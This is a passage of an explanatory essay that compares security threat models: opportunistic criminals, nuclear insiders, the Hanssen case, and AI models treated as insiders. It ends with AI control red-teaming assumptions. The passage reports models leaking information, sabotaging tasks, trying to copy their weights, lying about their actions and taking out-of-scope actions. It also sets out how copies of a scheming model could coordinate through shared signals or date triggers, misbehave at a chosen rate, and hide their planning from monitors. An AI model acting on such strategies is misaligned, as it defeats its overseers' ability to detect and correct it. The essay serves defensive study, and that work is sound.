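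RAND's scale has no such procedure. RAND's 2026 report added new attack methods and defences but kept the 2024 definitions of the five classes, with the same budgets, staff and time. Blaze and colleagues allowed for growth in their attackers' computing power, but RAND's definitions don't allow for changes in the price of skilled work. A company that chose OC3 in 2024 therefore has to work out whether $1 million still buys the same attacking capability.

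## When is it enough to plan for opportunistic attackers?

Planning only for opportunistic attackers, who take the easiest target and move on when one is hard, can be enough when the attackers want money, victims can recover from their losses, and defenders can see which attacks are happening. Such attackers are the main threat to most people who use the internet. Most of these people have never decided how strong an attacker to plan for, and most come to little harm.

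Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, tried to explain why careless users so often avoid harm. They cited a survey in which 90% of people reused passwords and 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet fewer than 5% of users lost control of an account each year, according to estimates. If security were only as strong as its weakest link, criminals should have robbed the careless majority repeatedly.

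The weakest-link rule assumes that one attacker is studying one defender. Herley pointed out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that this can't be true for everybody. Even if the world had two million cybercriminals, two billion internet users would outnumber them by a thousand to one.

### Why criminals ignore most weak points

A criminal who attacks for money has to cover the cost of failed attempts as well as successful ones. For each person attacked,

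Average profit = s × G − c

where s is the share of attempts that end in money, G is the yield from each success, and c is the cost per target. The figures below are invented, but they show why a more effective attack can be a worse business.

| | Mass email | Personally researched message |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per target | $0.001 | $5 |
| Success rate | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Yield per success | $200 | $200 |
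| Average yield per target | $0.004 | $2 |
| Average profit per target | $0.003 | −$3 |

The personal message succeeds 500 times as often as the mass email but loses $3 per recipient, while a million mass emails earn $3,000. To break even, it would have to bring in $500 per success. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, calls an attack scalable if its cost hardly depends on how many people it reaches. An attacker who must put effort into each victim reaches far fewer people, so they need victims who are worth much more than average and whose wealth they can see before attacking.

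Florêncio and Herley use the example of people who choose their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose 1% of people do this, a program can find the dog's name for 1% of people, and it can find the bank username for 1%. If the three are independent, a criminal gets into one account for every million people attacked. If each account holds $100, the criminal makes an average of a hundredth of a cent per person attacked. If a hundred criminals have the same idea, they all get into the same accounts, and each can expect only a hundredth of that.

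People who use their dog's name as a password are therefore safe from this attack largely because so few others do. Florêncio and Herley conclude that the number of people who share a bad habit matters at least as much as how weak the habit is. Careful users also help careless ones by making the attack less profitable.

To avoid wasted effort, an attacker has to pick out the worthwhile targets, which are hard to recognise. In Herley's example, one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts. The attacker therefore has to find a visible feature that is 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among everyone else. For comparison, a mammogram is about 14.5 times as likely to come back positive for a woman with breast cancer as for one without it. With a test that good, the attacker would find one worthwhile target in about 690 attempts.

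The same problem explains why email fraudsters tell implausible stories. According to Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, such a story puts off almost everyone who would eventually have become suspicious, so the fraudster spends time only on the few people who are likely to pay.

A thief who gets into a bank account also has to get the money out. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit accomplices, called money mules, to receive the stolen money and send it on by a method the bank can't reverse. Each mule is useful only once or twice, and Herley argues that the supply of mules, rather than the supply of stolen passwords, limits this kind of theft.

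Florêncio and Herley's model covers attackers who want money and don't care whom they take it from. It excludes personal enemies, people who want fame, and well-resourced groups that pursue one target for months. A misaligned AI doesn't need to make a profit, so the model's profit calculations can't show which weak points it would leave alone. This is true even of an AI that misbehaves only when it is convenient, which might look like an opportunistic attacker.

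### Spending money where the attacks are

Banks and card companies can treat fraud as a running cost. Suppose a card company handles $50 billion of purchases a year and budgets 0.1% of that, or $50 million, for fraud. It tightens its checks if losses rise to $70 million, and may relax them if losses fall to $30 million and it finds that it is turning away too many genuine customers. Florêncio and Herley suggest that better fraud detection may be a bank's best investment, because it protects careful and careless customers alike. They also note that the chip-and-PIN system kept handling several hundred million transactions a day, with apparently manageable fraud, after researchers found a serious flaw in it.

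Software owners use a similar approach to decide which flaws to fix first. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a public catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It had 1,526 entries in February 2026, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, and 991 of them had been exploited in the previous 12 months.

Most organisations can't keep up with even this short list. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws in their systems in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to finish a fix rose from 32 days to 43, while the median number of catalogued flaws per organisation rose from 11 to 16. Exploiting a vulnerability was the first step in 31% of breaches, up from 20%, making it the most common way in for the first time.

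Faster patching alone is unlikely to solve this. In each of the four years that Verizon compared, 60 to 70% of the catalogued flaws were still open a week after detection, so the choice of which to fix first matters a great deal. Verizon examined about 1,000 flaws over six years and found that recent exploitation is a good guide to that choice. The chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days falls by about half after a month without exploitation. It halves again at 90 days, and again at around nine months. After a year, it is about the same as for a flaw that nobody has ever exploited. Verizon suggests that fixing a recently exploited flaw that isn't yet in the catalogue may be wiser than fixing a listed one that hasn't been exploited recently.

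*The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, by Allodi, Massacci and Williams, argues that attackers who already have a working exploit have little reason to develop another, because each new one takes a lot of work up front. The model predicts that mass attackers will use only one vulnerability per version of a program, prefer vulnerabilities that are easy to exploit and be slow to adopt new ones. Data from two million attack signatures supported all three predictions.

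A flaw gets onto the list of known exploited flaws only after somebody has been attacked through it, so patching from the list suits an organisation that is unlikely to be the first victim. An embassy or a leading AI company can't assume it won't be the first.

### The case against assuming the worst everywhere

In a well-known joke about excessive caution, James Mickens, then a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, divided all adversaries into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, and everyone else. His 2014 column *This World of Ours* argued that a good password and some suspicion of strange emails are probably enough against everyone else, while nothing is enough against Mossad. If he is right, elaborate precautions are a waste of effort for almost everybody, because they are unnecessary against ordinary attackers and useless against Mossad.

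In his 2010 essay *Worst-Case Thinking*, the security writer Bruce Schneier objected to imagining a disaster and then acting as if it were likely. He argued that this considers only half of the decision, because precautions have costs and risks too. The same reasoning can also support opposite conclusions. For example, if a country builds a nuclear plant, the plant might melt down, but if it doesn't, the country might run short of power and fall apart.

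Herley's objection in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) starts from the fact that a break-in can show that a system is insecure, but no period without one can show that it is secure, because one may still happen. He had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which doesn't prove that the password was safe.

Suppose an expert says that every password shorter than eight characters is insecure. To refute this, someone would have to find a short password that is secure, but nobody can observe that a password is secure. The same goes for any claim that a precaution is necessary. The list of precautions can grow as new attacks appear, but no observation can shorten it, so mistaken advice accumulates. The advice may even become impossible to follow. Someone who followed the rule to use a different password everywhere,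 with 100 random 40-bit passwords, would have to remember 4,525 bits, including which password belongs to which account, which is equivalent to memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi.

Herley's argument also explains why overestimating an attacker is harder to notice than underestimating one. An AI developer who overestimates a model's abilities could keep spending money on the extra safeguards indefinitely.

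Herley doesn't conclude that the precautions are worthless, but he wants anyone who recommends one to state the conditions under which it should make a visible difference, so that others can check. This standard would also help experts rank precautions, which they do inconsistently. He cites a survey of 231 experts that found great variation in the importance they gave to different pieces of advice.

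### When the worst case is still the right assumption

Schneier's objection is strongest when losses are frequent and small enough to average out. A bank that suffers 10,000 frauds a year at $1,000 each loses $10 million a year, which it can plan for. A company with a one in 1,000 chance each year of losing $10 billion has the same average loss, but it may not survive long enough afterward to make up the money. Its managers can therefore weigh costs against benefits, as Schneier wants, and still decide to prepare for a very strong attacker.

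The same reasoning applies to irreversible losses. A bank can cancel a fraudulent transfer, but nobody can undo the theft of a secret or a release of radioactive material. Herley accepts that the traditional rule of blocking every attack applies if the asset is infinitely valuable or attacks cost nothing. No asset is infinitely valuable, so the designer still has to limit which attacks to defend against, as nuclear regulators do.

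Mickens's joke leaves out everyone between the spammer and Mossad, including the crime syndicates and lesser state operations that appear on graded scales of attackers. It also treats attackers as fixed, although they adapt. Florêncio and Herley discuss bank accounts that require a one-time code as well as a password. Criminals could attack these accounts too, but had little reason to while equally valuable accounts had only a password. If every bank introduced codes, criminals would have more reason to attack accounts that use them, and past attacks would become a poorer guide to future ones.

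Adaptation matters most when an attacker has chosen one target. A burglar who finds a locked door can try the house next door, so each owner only needs to be more trouble than the neighbours. But someone who wants a particular document from one house will look for another way in, so that house's security depends on its weakest point.

Herley's demand for evidence is hard to meet when the events are rare. He himself points out that passengers on a ship with lifeboats have the same voyage as passengers on a ship without them, unless the ship sinks. He also calculates that if an attack hits one user in a million each year, showing that a precaution against it works would probably take data on millions of users over several years. The owner of a single site would need about three million years without a disaster to be 95% confident, from experience alone, that the annual chance of one is below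 one in a million.

In such cases a record without incidents is almost no evidence of safety, and defenders have to reason from what an attacker could do. They can still avoid some of the waste that Herley describes. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should develop through counterexamples, much as scientific theories do. A red team can look for counterexamples by creating the conditions under which a safeguard is supposed to make a difference. If the safeguard makes no difference in repeated tests that reproduce those conditions well, its owner has a reason to remove it. Such tests are harder to arrange for a reactor or an AI model than for a lifeboat, because nobody can be sure that they resemble the real attack.

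### AI makes individual attention cheaper

Most of this economic protection depends on skilled work being expensive. In the earlier example, the personally researched message lost money because it cost $5 per person. If an AI model cut that to 50 cents, the message would make an average profit of $1.50. It would break even on victims who yielded only $50, so attackers could profit from ordinary people as well as rich ones.

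Signs of such a change appeared in 2026. IBM (2026), which sells security services, reported that AI played a part in one in four malicious breaches, 56% more than the year before, and that attacks were getting faster and cheaper to launch. Most of the breaches involving AI used deepfake impersonation or malware made with AI.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The median account holder had used AI for 16 distinct attack techniques, a range that five years earlier might have suggested a well-resourced group. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain some of the increase. Attackers' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the other parts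 of the risk score. The score measures how worrying the activity was rather than whether it succeeded.

Attackers in the same data mostly used familiar techniques. Verizon examined 793 of Anthropic's cases and found that the median technique appeared in 55 known pieces of malicious software. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example. Phishing made up 44% of the break-in methods for which attackers sought AI help, but it was still the first step in 16% of breaches, the same as the year before. AI help had apparently not made phishing more successful against organisations by the end of October 2025, when Verizon's breach data stop. Verizon says its data predate the latest frontier models.

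A defence that relies on attackers being short of time can fail even when they use only familiar techniques. Verizon advises fixing recently exploited flaws first, on the assumption that attackers can develop and maintain only a limited number of exploits at once, but warns that AI could overturn that assumption. AI could also help attackers recognise worthwhile victims by reading what potential victims have published about themselves.

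Cheap AI work does less to help a thief get stolen money out of a bank. Even if an attack costs almost nothing, banks' fraud checks and the shortage of money mules still help protect consumers. Companies have less of this protection because a ransomware gang, which locks or steals a company's data and demands payment, gets its money directly from the victim. In Verizon's data, 31% of ransomware victims paid, and the median payment was $139,875. If the average payment were the same, a gang would collect about $43,000 per victim, counting those who refused. If it succeeded against one in every hundred companies it tried, it could spend up to $430 on each attempt. At $10 for a day of expert-level AI work, the price supposed earlier for RAND's attackers, that would buy 43 days of work on each company, including those once too small to bother with.

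## How do organisations plan for insiders, and is an AI model one?

Making a site hard to enter deters opportunistic attackers, but not insiders, who are already there. *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (IAEA, 2020) defines an insider as anyone with authorised access to a nuclear site, its work or its sensitive information who could commit or assist a malicious act. By that definition, every manager, guard and visiting inspector is an insider, however loyal. The guide uses the term "insider adversary" only for someone who knowingly does harm.

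Insiders have up to three advantages over outsiders: access, authority and knowledge. One can be enough. A manager at headquarters who seldom visits the plant could still issue a false delivery order using their authority. Insiders can also wait for the best moment, or steal material in amounts too small for instruments to detect.

### Kinds of insider

The IAEA sorts insiders by whether they know what they are doing, how much they take part and whether they would use force.

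| Kind | What they do | What they will risk |
|---|---|---|
| Unwitting | Help an adversary without realising it, for example by clicking a malicious link | Nothing knowingly |
| Passive | Give information to an adversary and do nothing else | Likely to stop if they would probably be identified |
| Active, non-violent | Use stealth or deceit, for example to steal material or disable an alarm | May risk detection of the act, but probably not their own identification |
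| Active, violent | The same, but also willing to use force against staff | Prepared for a confrontation |

Detecting a theft is different from identifying the thief, since a missing container shows only that something was stolen. Guards can also use the categories to know what to expect. A non-violent insider will stop when challenged, while a violent one calls for the same response as an armed outsider.

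Plain mistakes fit none of the four categories. The IAEA defines an unwitting insider as someone whom an adversary exploits, so a technician who deletes the wrong file doesn't count. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) criticised the agency's earlier definitions for concentrating on malice. They describe a worker at the Ignalina nuclear plant who allegedly put a virus into its control system to show that security was poor, hoping for a reward. They also discuss the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The best evidence suggests that an army scientist sent them to revive interest in the threat of anthrax, perhaps without intending to kill anyone. Since then, the IAEA has stopped defining every insider as an adversary, but its definition still concerns deliberate acts.

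### Trusting most people and limiting each of them

An employer can't withhold access from everyone who might misuse it, because nobody would be left to do the work. The IAEA's measures are therefore meant to reduce the number of disloyal people and then to limit what any one of them can do.

The operator first vets applicants by checking their identity and qualifications and looking for possible motives such as debt, addiction, a grievance or an extreme ideology. It repeats the checks during employment because circumstances change, and does so more often for a network administrator than for someone in human resources.

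Once people are at work, they get only the computer permissions their jobs require, under the principle of least privilege. Operators also divide places, duties, working hours and information so that one person is unlikely to have everything an attack needs. Where the most dangerous material is in use, they may apply a two-person rule. Both people must be able to see each other and the material clearly, and must know enough to recognise an unauthorised act. The IAEA advises rotating the pairs, because long friendship can make people complacent.

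Operators monitor whatever these limits still allow. They record who enters or tries to enter sensitive areas, and may set up decoy files that no honest employee has a reason to open. Fear of dismissal or prosecution may deter some people, and decent working conditions may remove their reasons for turning against the employer.

These measures assume that insiders have access, but that only a few are malicious and few of those work together. A two-person rule fails if both people are disloyal, much as a group of computers fails when too many of them are Byzantine. The IAEA acknowledges that collusion is hard to plan for because there are so many combinations of people. A site with 1,000 employees has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million groups of three. The agency suggests evaluating the measures that make collusion difficult, such as separating duties, instead of examining every combination.

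### Where these assumptions fail

According to Bunn and Sagan, insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Vetting misses some of these insiders because they were trustworthy when hired. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear plant for many years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. Vetting can also miss people who are already disloyal. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed lie detector tests while he was spying for Moscow.

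Even loyal staff can be forced to help an attacker. In 2004, the Northern Bank in Belfast required two managers to open its vault. Thieves took both managers' families hostage and left with £26 million. Prosecutors later accused one manager of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. The two-person rule depended on at least one manager refusing to cooperate with a thief, and the kidnappers gave both the same reason to cooperate.

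Security planners tend to underestimate collusion. Bunn and Sagan cite a survey in which most nuclear security experts rated a single insider as a highly credible threat, but none said the same of a group of insiders. Yet conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in one database of insider cases. In 1984, two of her bodyguards killed Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister. Both were Sikhs, and a few months earlier she had ordered an attack on separatists in the Sikhs' holiest temple. Her security staff had proposed moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter, but she refused for political reasons. Adding guards can also add insiders. In the same database, guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

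In a study of computer sabotage by insiders, 97% of the saboteurs had worried a supervisor or co-worker beforehand, and 92% of the attacks followed a setback such as a dismissal or demotion. But the study included only saboteurs, so it doesn't show how many other employees behaved just as worryingly and did no harm. A manager therefore can't use the 97% to predict who will commit sabotage.

Measures that look sound on paper may also fail in daily use. At a Russian institute that Bunn visited, staff switched off the more sensitive of two radiation detectors every Thursday because work next door kept setting it off, so every employee knew on which day a theft was less likely to be detected. At the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, the company that supplied the guards told them up to three weeks ahead which buildings a mock attack would target. The guards earned outstanding scores, but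 these were weak evidence of how they would handle a surprise attack.

### Robert Hanssen and the unread log

Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001 while working for the FBI, mostly in the units responsible for catching Soviet spies. He revealed the identities of dozens of American sources and contributed to the execution of at least three. The US Department of Justice (DOJ) had its inspector general investigate how he had gone undetected for so long.

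The FBI had largely trusted its employees to stay loyal, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003). In 25 years, it never gave Hanssen a lie detector test or asked him to disclose his finances. It re-examined his background once, 20 years after hiring him. He paid Soviet cash into an account in his own name at a bank one block from FBI headquarters.

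Hanssen also used the FBI's case database to check whether anyone suspected him. He searched for his own name, his address and the places where he left packages for the Russians. The database could log such searches, but the FBI reviewed the log only after an allegation of wrongdoing, and nobody had made one. The Inspector General concluded that an audit would have flagged him for investigation.

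The FBI had other warnings about Hanssen. He broke into colleagues' computers and then reported it as a demonstration of poor security. When technicians found password-cracking software on his machine, he said he had needed it to connect a printer. Neither incident went into his personnel or security file. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor about unexplained cash in Hanssen's house, but the supervisor took no action. When the FBI did search for a spy, it spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer, partly because it was reluctant to suspect its own staff.

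Hanssen told investigators that if he had thought the risk of detection was very great, he "would never have done it." He said financial disclosure would have deterred him most. This fits the covert participant in cryptography, who cheats only when the chance of being caught is low enough. But his account may be unreliable, since he had lied for two decades, and he wasn't always so cautious. In 1993, he approached a Russian officer in a garage and introduced himself as an FBI agent who had spied for the KGB. There is stronger evidence that audits would have exposed him than that they would have deterred him.

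The Inspector General recommended a permanent unit to look for spies inside the FBI, regular checks on computer use and closer scrutiny of employees with unusually broad access. Four years later, Route Fifty's *Auditors give FBI tech fixes mixed marks* (2007) reported that security had improved, although some of the changes were incomplete.

### The case for treating AI models as insiders

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that the US government should extend its existing programmes for human insiders to AI models with privileged access. In their summary of official definitions, insider risk arises when someone with authorised access does something that could damage national security, whether or not they mean to.

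AI models now have the kind of access insiders have. They run on the Pentagon's classified networks, and its general AI platform has more than 1.3 million users. In research settings, models have disclosed information without permission, sabotaged tasks and tried to copy their own weights elsewhere. In a government agency, those actions could amount to a leak, sabotage or theft. Some models have also lied about their actions or secretly gained access to restricted tools. But the official rules on insiders mostly refer to "a person" or "personnel", so a model may fall outside programmes that would cover an employee doing the same job.

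US definitions of insider risk are broader than the IAEA's categories because they include carelessness and mistakes. An agency could therefore restrict and monitor a model without first showing that it is malicious or settling whether an incident was an accident or an attack.

Incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026 show why this is useful. In four cybersecurity tests, its Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A model that mistakes a real computer for a practice target and attacks it may do as much harm as a hostile model. Guarding against the mistake requires a correctly configured test, while guarding against a hostile model requires safeguards that still work when the model tries to get past them.

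Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that prevent harm even if a model gets past both. These measures correspond roughly to vetting, surveillance and the separation of duties. They also want agencies to define in advance what behaviour would lead to a model losing its access.

They acknowledge that a model that misbehaves in an artificial test won't necessarily do so at work. Their claim that the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people is harder to justify. The harm may be the same, since a leaked document is equally public whoever leaked it. But a defence also depends on what causes the harm and how the insider responds to being watched, and models differ from people in both respects.

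Extending an insider programme to cover an AI model wouldn't make the model safe. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that even leading AI developers admit they can't yet defend against sophisticated human insiders, such as employees working with a foreign intelligence service.

### What an employer can learn about a model

A developer can find out much more about a model than the FBI could about Hanssen. Paul Martin, a former head of the British government's protective security agency, and Sarah Mercer, an AI researcher, compare human and AI insiders in *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025). They point out that models are endlessly patient and that a tester can run many automated tests very quickly.

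A tester can return a model to the same starting state and repeat a test with one detail changed. This isn't possible with a human candidate, who remembers the last interview, and nobody could rerun Hanssen's career with audits in place to see whether he would still have spied. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent runs, the tester can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about one run in 1,000 under those conditions.

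The UK's AI Security Institute has tried something close to vetting AI models for a particular job. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four leading models would try to sabotage safety research while acting as coding assistants inside an AI lab. They found no confirmed attempts, which is reassuring only about the situations they tested.

Vetting once isn't enough for people or models. Martin and Mercer note that most known human insiders turned against their employers after joining. A model could also change when its developer updates it, someone rewrites its instructions or an outsider manipulates it. An organisation can at least test each new version before giving it the old version's access, which is easier than noticing that an employee has become bitter.

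Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and an overseer can often read it. Martin and Mercer warn against treating this text as a literal record of how the model reached its answer. They add that people's explanations of their own decisions have the same weakness. Hanssen said he stopped spying in 1991 out of guilt, but the Inspector General was sceptical because Hanssen stopped just as the Soviet Union collapsed and a new search for spies began. Investigators can likewise treat a model's stated reasons as evidence to check against what it did.

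A developer may also have records of nearly everything its models do. After the four incidents, Anthropic scanned a large collection of transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. An AI developer can have every record read, which the FBI didn't do with its record of Hanssen's searches. But the only reader fast enough may be another copy of the model under investigation, and it could miss something if the copies share a reason to overlook it.

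### Scale and punishment

An employee can attend to only a few things at once, whereas a model may run as thousands of copies, often with access to more data than any one person would have. If 10,000 copies each took 100 actions a day, checking every action at a rate of one a minute would take more than 2,000 people working eight-hour days. Physical barriers also help less. The IAEA warns that an insider with privileged computer access might tamper with several physically separate systems at the same time, so for computer systems it relies more on prevention, detection and response than on delay.

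The threat of punishment may not deter an AI model at all. *The Unwitting Accomplice Behind the Modern Insider Threat*, from ISACA, an association of information security professionals, points out that traditional programmes assumed a human with a known identity, clear accountability and definable intentions. The IAEA expects a passive insider to stop if they are likely to be identified, because they can then be dismissed or imprisoned. A model has no salary or freedom to lose. Its developer could retrain it or shut it down, but that would deter it only if it wanted to avoid either. Martin and Mercer suggest deterring the outsiders who might plant or manipulate a model by convincing them that the attempt would fail. That wouldn't affect a model whose harmful aim came from its own training.

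The IAEA's distinction between violent and non-violent insiders may still be useful if restated for software. A developer needs to know whether a model would stop when challenged or try to finish what it was doing before anyone could revoke its access. If the developer can't tell, the cautious assumption is that the model wouldn't stop.

### Ten thousand employees and ten thousand copies

Human employees and copies of an AI model differ most in how disloyalty is spread among them. Suppose, for illustration, that one organisation has 10,000 employees, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being disloyal. Another uses 10,000 copies of one AI model, and there is a 5% chance that training gave the model, and therefore every copy, a hostile aim.

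| | 10,000 employees | 10,000 copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number disloyal | 10 | 500 |
| Actual number disloyal | Between 3 and 18, 99% of the time | None (95%) or all 10,000 (5%) |
| Chance of at least one | 99.995% | 5% |
| Chance that two given reviewers are both disloyal | 0.1% × 0.1% = one in a million | 5% |
| Chance that three are | One in a billion | 5% |

The expected number of 500 is misleading for the model, because there are never 500 hostile copies. An organisation that planned for 500 would be overprepared 95% of the time and badly underprepared the other 5%.

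Each extra human reviewer divides the chance of complete failure by 1,000, but extra copies of one model do not reduce the risk from an aim they all share. The copies may still catch ordinary mistakes, and a manager who saw this could wrongly conclude that they also protected against disloyalty.

In this example, two copies of a model are 50,000 times as likely to both be hostile as two employees are to both be disloyal. Most of the gap comes from assuming that a model is more likely to be hostile than an employee is to be disloyal. If each copy had an independent 5% chance of being hostile, both would be hostile 0.25% of the time, which is already 2,500 times the figure for employees. The copies' shared aim makes the chance another 20 times higher. If 5% is far too high, sharing an aim matters more. At 0.1%, the same chance as for an employee, two copies would both be hostile 1,000 times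 as often as two employees would both be disloyal.

The human figures are also too optimistic, since people's loyalties aren't fully independent. Gandhi's bodyguards shared a grievance, and the kidnappers in Belfast put the same pressure on both managers. If one disloyal employee in ten could recruit the colleague who reviews their work, the chance that both were disloyal would rise from one in a million to about one in 10,000. That is still 500 times lower than the chance for the copies.

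A workforce of 10,000 almost certainly includes somebody disloyal, while the copies of the model are probably all harmless. If one traitor in any position could cause a disaster, the model would be the safer choice on these numbers. But the copies are much more dangerous than people where safety depends on one insider catching another.

### When copies share only part of an aim

Copies of a model may not all behave alike, since they receive different instructions and work on different tasks. Suppose there is still a 5% chance that the model has a hostile disposition, but each copy then acts on it only with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that two given copies both act is

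5% × q²

| q | Copies that act, if the model is hostile | Chance that one given copy acts | Chance that two given copies both act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | About 5,000 | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| 10% | About 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 1% | About 100 | 0.05% | 0.0005% |

Extra reviewers help again once q is below 100%. At 50%, each additional copy halves the chance that all of them are acting on the hostile aim. But multiplying the figures for single copies, as if they were independent, still underestimates the risk. At 10%, multiplying 0.5% by itself gives 0.0025%, but the true figure is 0.05%. The error is a factor of 20 in every row, because it depends only on the 5% chance that the model is hostile. In the last row, a single copy is less likely to be disloyal than a human employee, yet two copies are five times as likely as two employees to both be disloyal.

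Some evidence suggests that runs differ. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute reviewed 122 runs of seven models in cybersecurity tests with deliberately permissive conditions, and that 10 of the runs included actions outside the permitted scope. We can't estimate q from these figures, because they combine several models and because an action outside the permitted scope needn't reflect a hostile aim.

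The copies might also act together, even if they seldom act. Martin and Mercer mention experiments in which researchers trained models to change their behaviour on a certain date. A date could trigger every copy at once, and so could a phrase in a document that both the worker and its reviewer have to read. The two copies would not then be deciding independently, so when they did act, the risk would be close to that of copies with a fully shared aim.

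Having many copies can also make a hostile model easier to catch and stop. If each copy that acted had an independent 1% chance of being caught, 100 of them would give a 63% chance of at least one discovery, and 500 would give more than 99%. The discovery would also be evidence about every other copy. The FBI arrested Ames in 1994, but Hanssen remained in his job for seven more years. A developer that caught one copy could suspend all 10,000 that day, provided they hadn't already done something irreversible.

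### Reviewers from a different model

Martin and Mercer recommend having models from different vendors check each other's work, much as colleagues monitor one another. It is uncertain whether this restores independence. Nobody has measured how much the aims of different models overlap, but researchers have measured whether different models make the same mistakes.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared small models' errors on estimation questions. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.91, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. For answers from different models, the correlation was 0.37 to 0.60, so switching models reduced the shared error but left a good deal of it.

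A panel of different AI models can provide far fewer independent judgments than it has members. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), while nine independent judges would have been expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

It isn't clear how to choose models that differ enough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more similar errors among models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture, and also among the more accurate models. Two excellent reviewers would then be more likely to make the same mistakes than two weaker ones. The study of estimation questions, however, found no distinguishable effect of belonging to the same family.

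Mistakes are only a rough guide to aims. Two models might both find a question hard without wanting the same thing, or they might have learned the same bad aim from similar training and still make different mistakes. But the figures can show what is at stake. Suppose that two different models each have a 5% chance of being hostile, and that r is the correlation between one being hostile and the other being hostile. The chance that both are is

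0.05² + r × 0.05 × 0.95

With no correlation, this risk is 0.25%. If r were 0.39, the average correlation between the nine judges' errors, it would be about 2.1%. Using a second model instead of a second copy of the first would then cut the risk by somewhat more than half, but the risk would still be about eight times as high as with no correlation.

Pairing a model with a human reviewer looks far better. With the same invented figures, both would be disloyal only 5% × 0.1% of the time, or once in 20,000. But this calculation covers only disloyalty. The IAEA's two-person rule also requires each person to be able to recognise an unauthorised act and to stay alert, and someone who approves hundreds of pieces of a model's code a day may do neither.

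## What abilities should red teams grant a possibly scheming model?

A safeguard that catches a clumsy saboteur may miss a skilled one, so a red team playing a hostile AI model has to decide what the model can do before testing. For each ability, the team can assume the model has it or try to measure it. If the team assumes an ability the model lacks, the safeguards will look worse than they are, but if it relies on measurement, they may look better than they are because the model held back.

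### Six abilities that researchers assume

In Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* (2025), Buck Shlegeris lists what he and his colleagues usually assume. Redwood Research studies how to use AI models safely even if they are scheming. He calls the assumptions conservative, meaning that if they are wrong, the true risk is lower than the tests suggest. One of them concerns intent: the model is always trying to defeat its safeguards. The rest grant it six abilities:

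- It knows exactly which safeguards are in use.
- It knows a lot about the tasks it will receive.
- It plans very well, and none of the planning appears in the reasoning it writes down.
- All its copies can follow one coordinated strategy.
- The copies can settle on a common signal without discussing it.
- It can misbehave at a chosen rate, such as once in 10,000 times.

Two people who lose each other in a department store may both walk to the main entrance, because each expects the other to go there. Game theorists call such a choice a Schelling point. If copies of a model could find one without people noticing, they could coordinate without exchanging messages.

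The rate at which a model chooses to misbehave matters because a developer can run only a limited number of tests. A model that misbehaved once in 10,000 runs would have a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 test runs without misbehaving, and would then misbehave about 100 times in a million uses. But if it misjudged the rate and misbehaved once in 100 runs, the tests would produce about 30 incidents.

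Shlegeris doesn't assume that the model is arbitrarily good at carrying out the harmful act itself. If he did, every safeguard would fail, since some action would always get past it. "We have to be non-conservative somewhere in our planning," he writes. In Redwood's original control experiments, a model wrote code with deliberately hidden flaws, and some of that code got past all the safeguards. The researchers measured how often this happened and used that share as a cautious estimate of the risk, rather than concluding that the safeguards were worthless.

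The rules of such a test separate planning from execution:

1. The red team studies the kind of tasks the model will receive, practises against the monitor (the program or model that checks the work) and calculates how often to attack.
2. It trains the model to follow the resulting plan.
3. The model carries out the plan on tasks the red team has never seen, without further help.

The plan is therefore as good as people can make it, but the model's own skill decides whether it succeeds.

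*GDM AI Control Roadmap* (Phuong, Jenner and colleagues, July 2026), a Google DeepMind plan, makes worst-case assumptions about the attacker and calls this standard practice in cybersecurity. But product certifiers and banks often plan for a weaker attacker.

### Why assume an ability instead of testing it?

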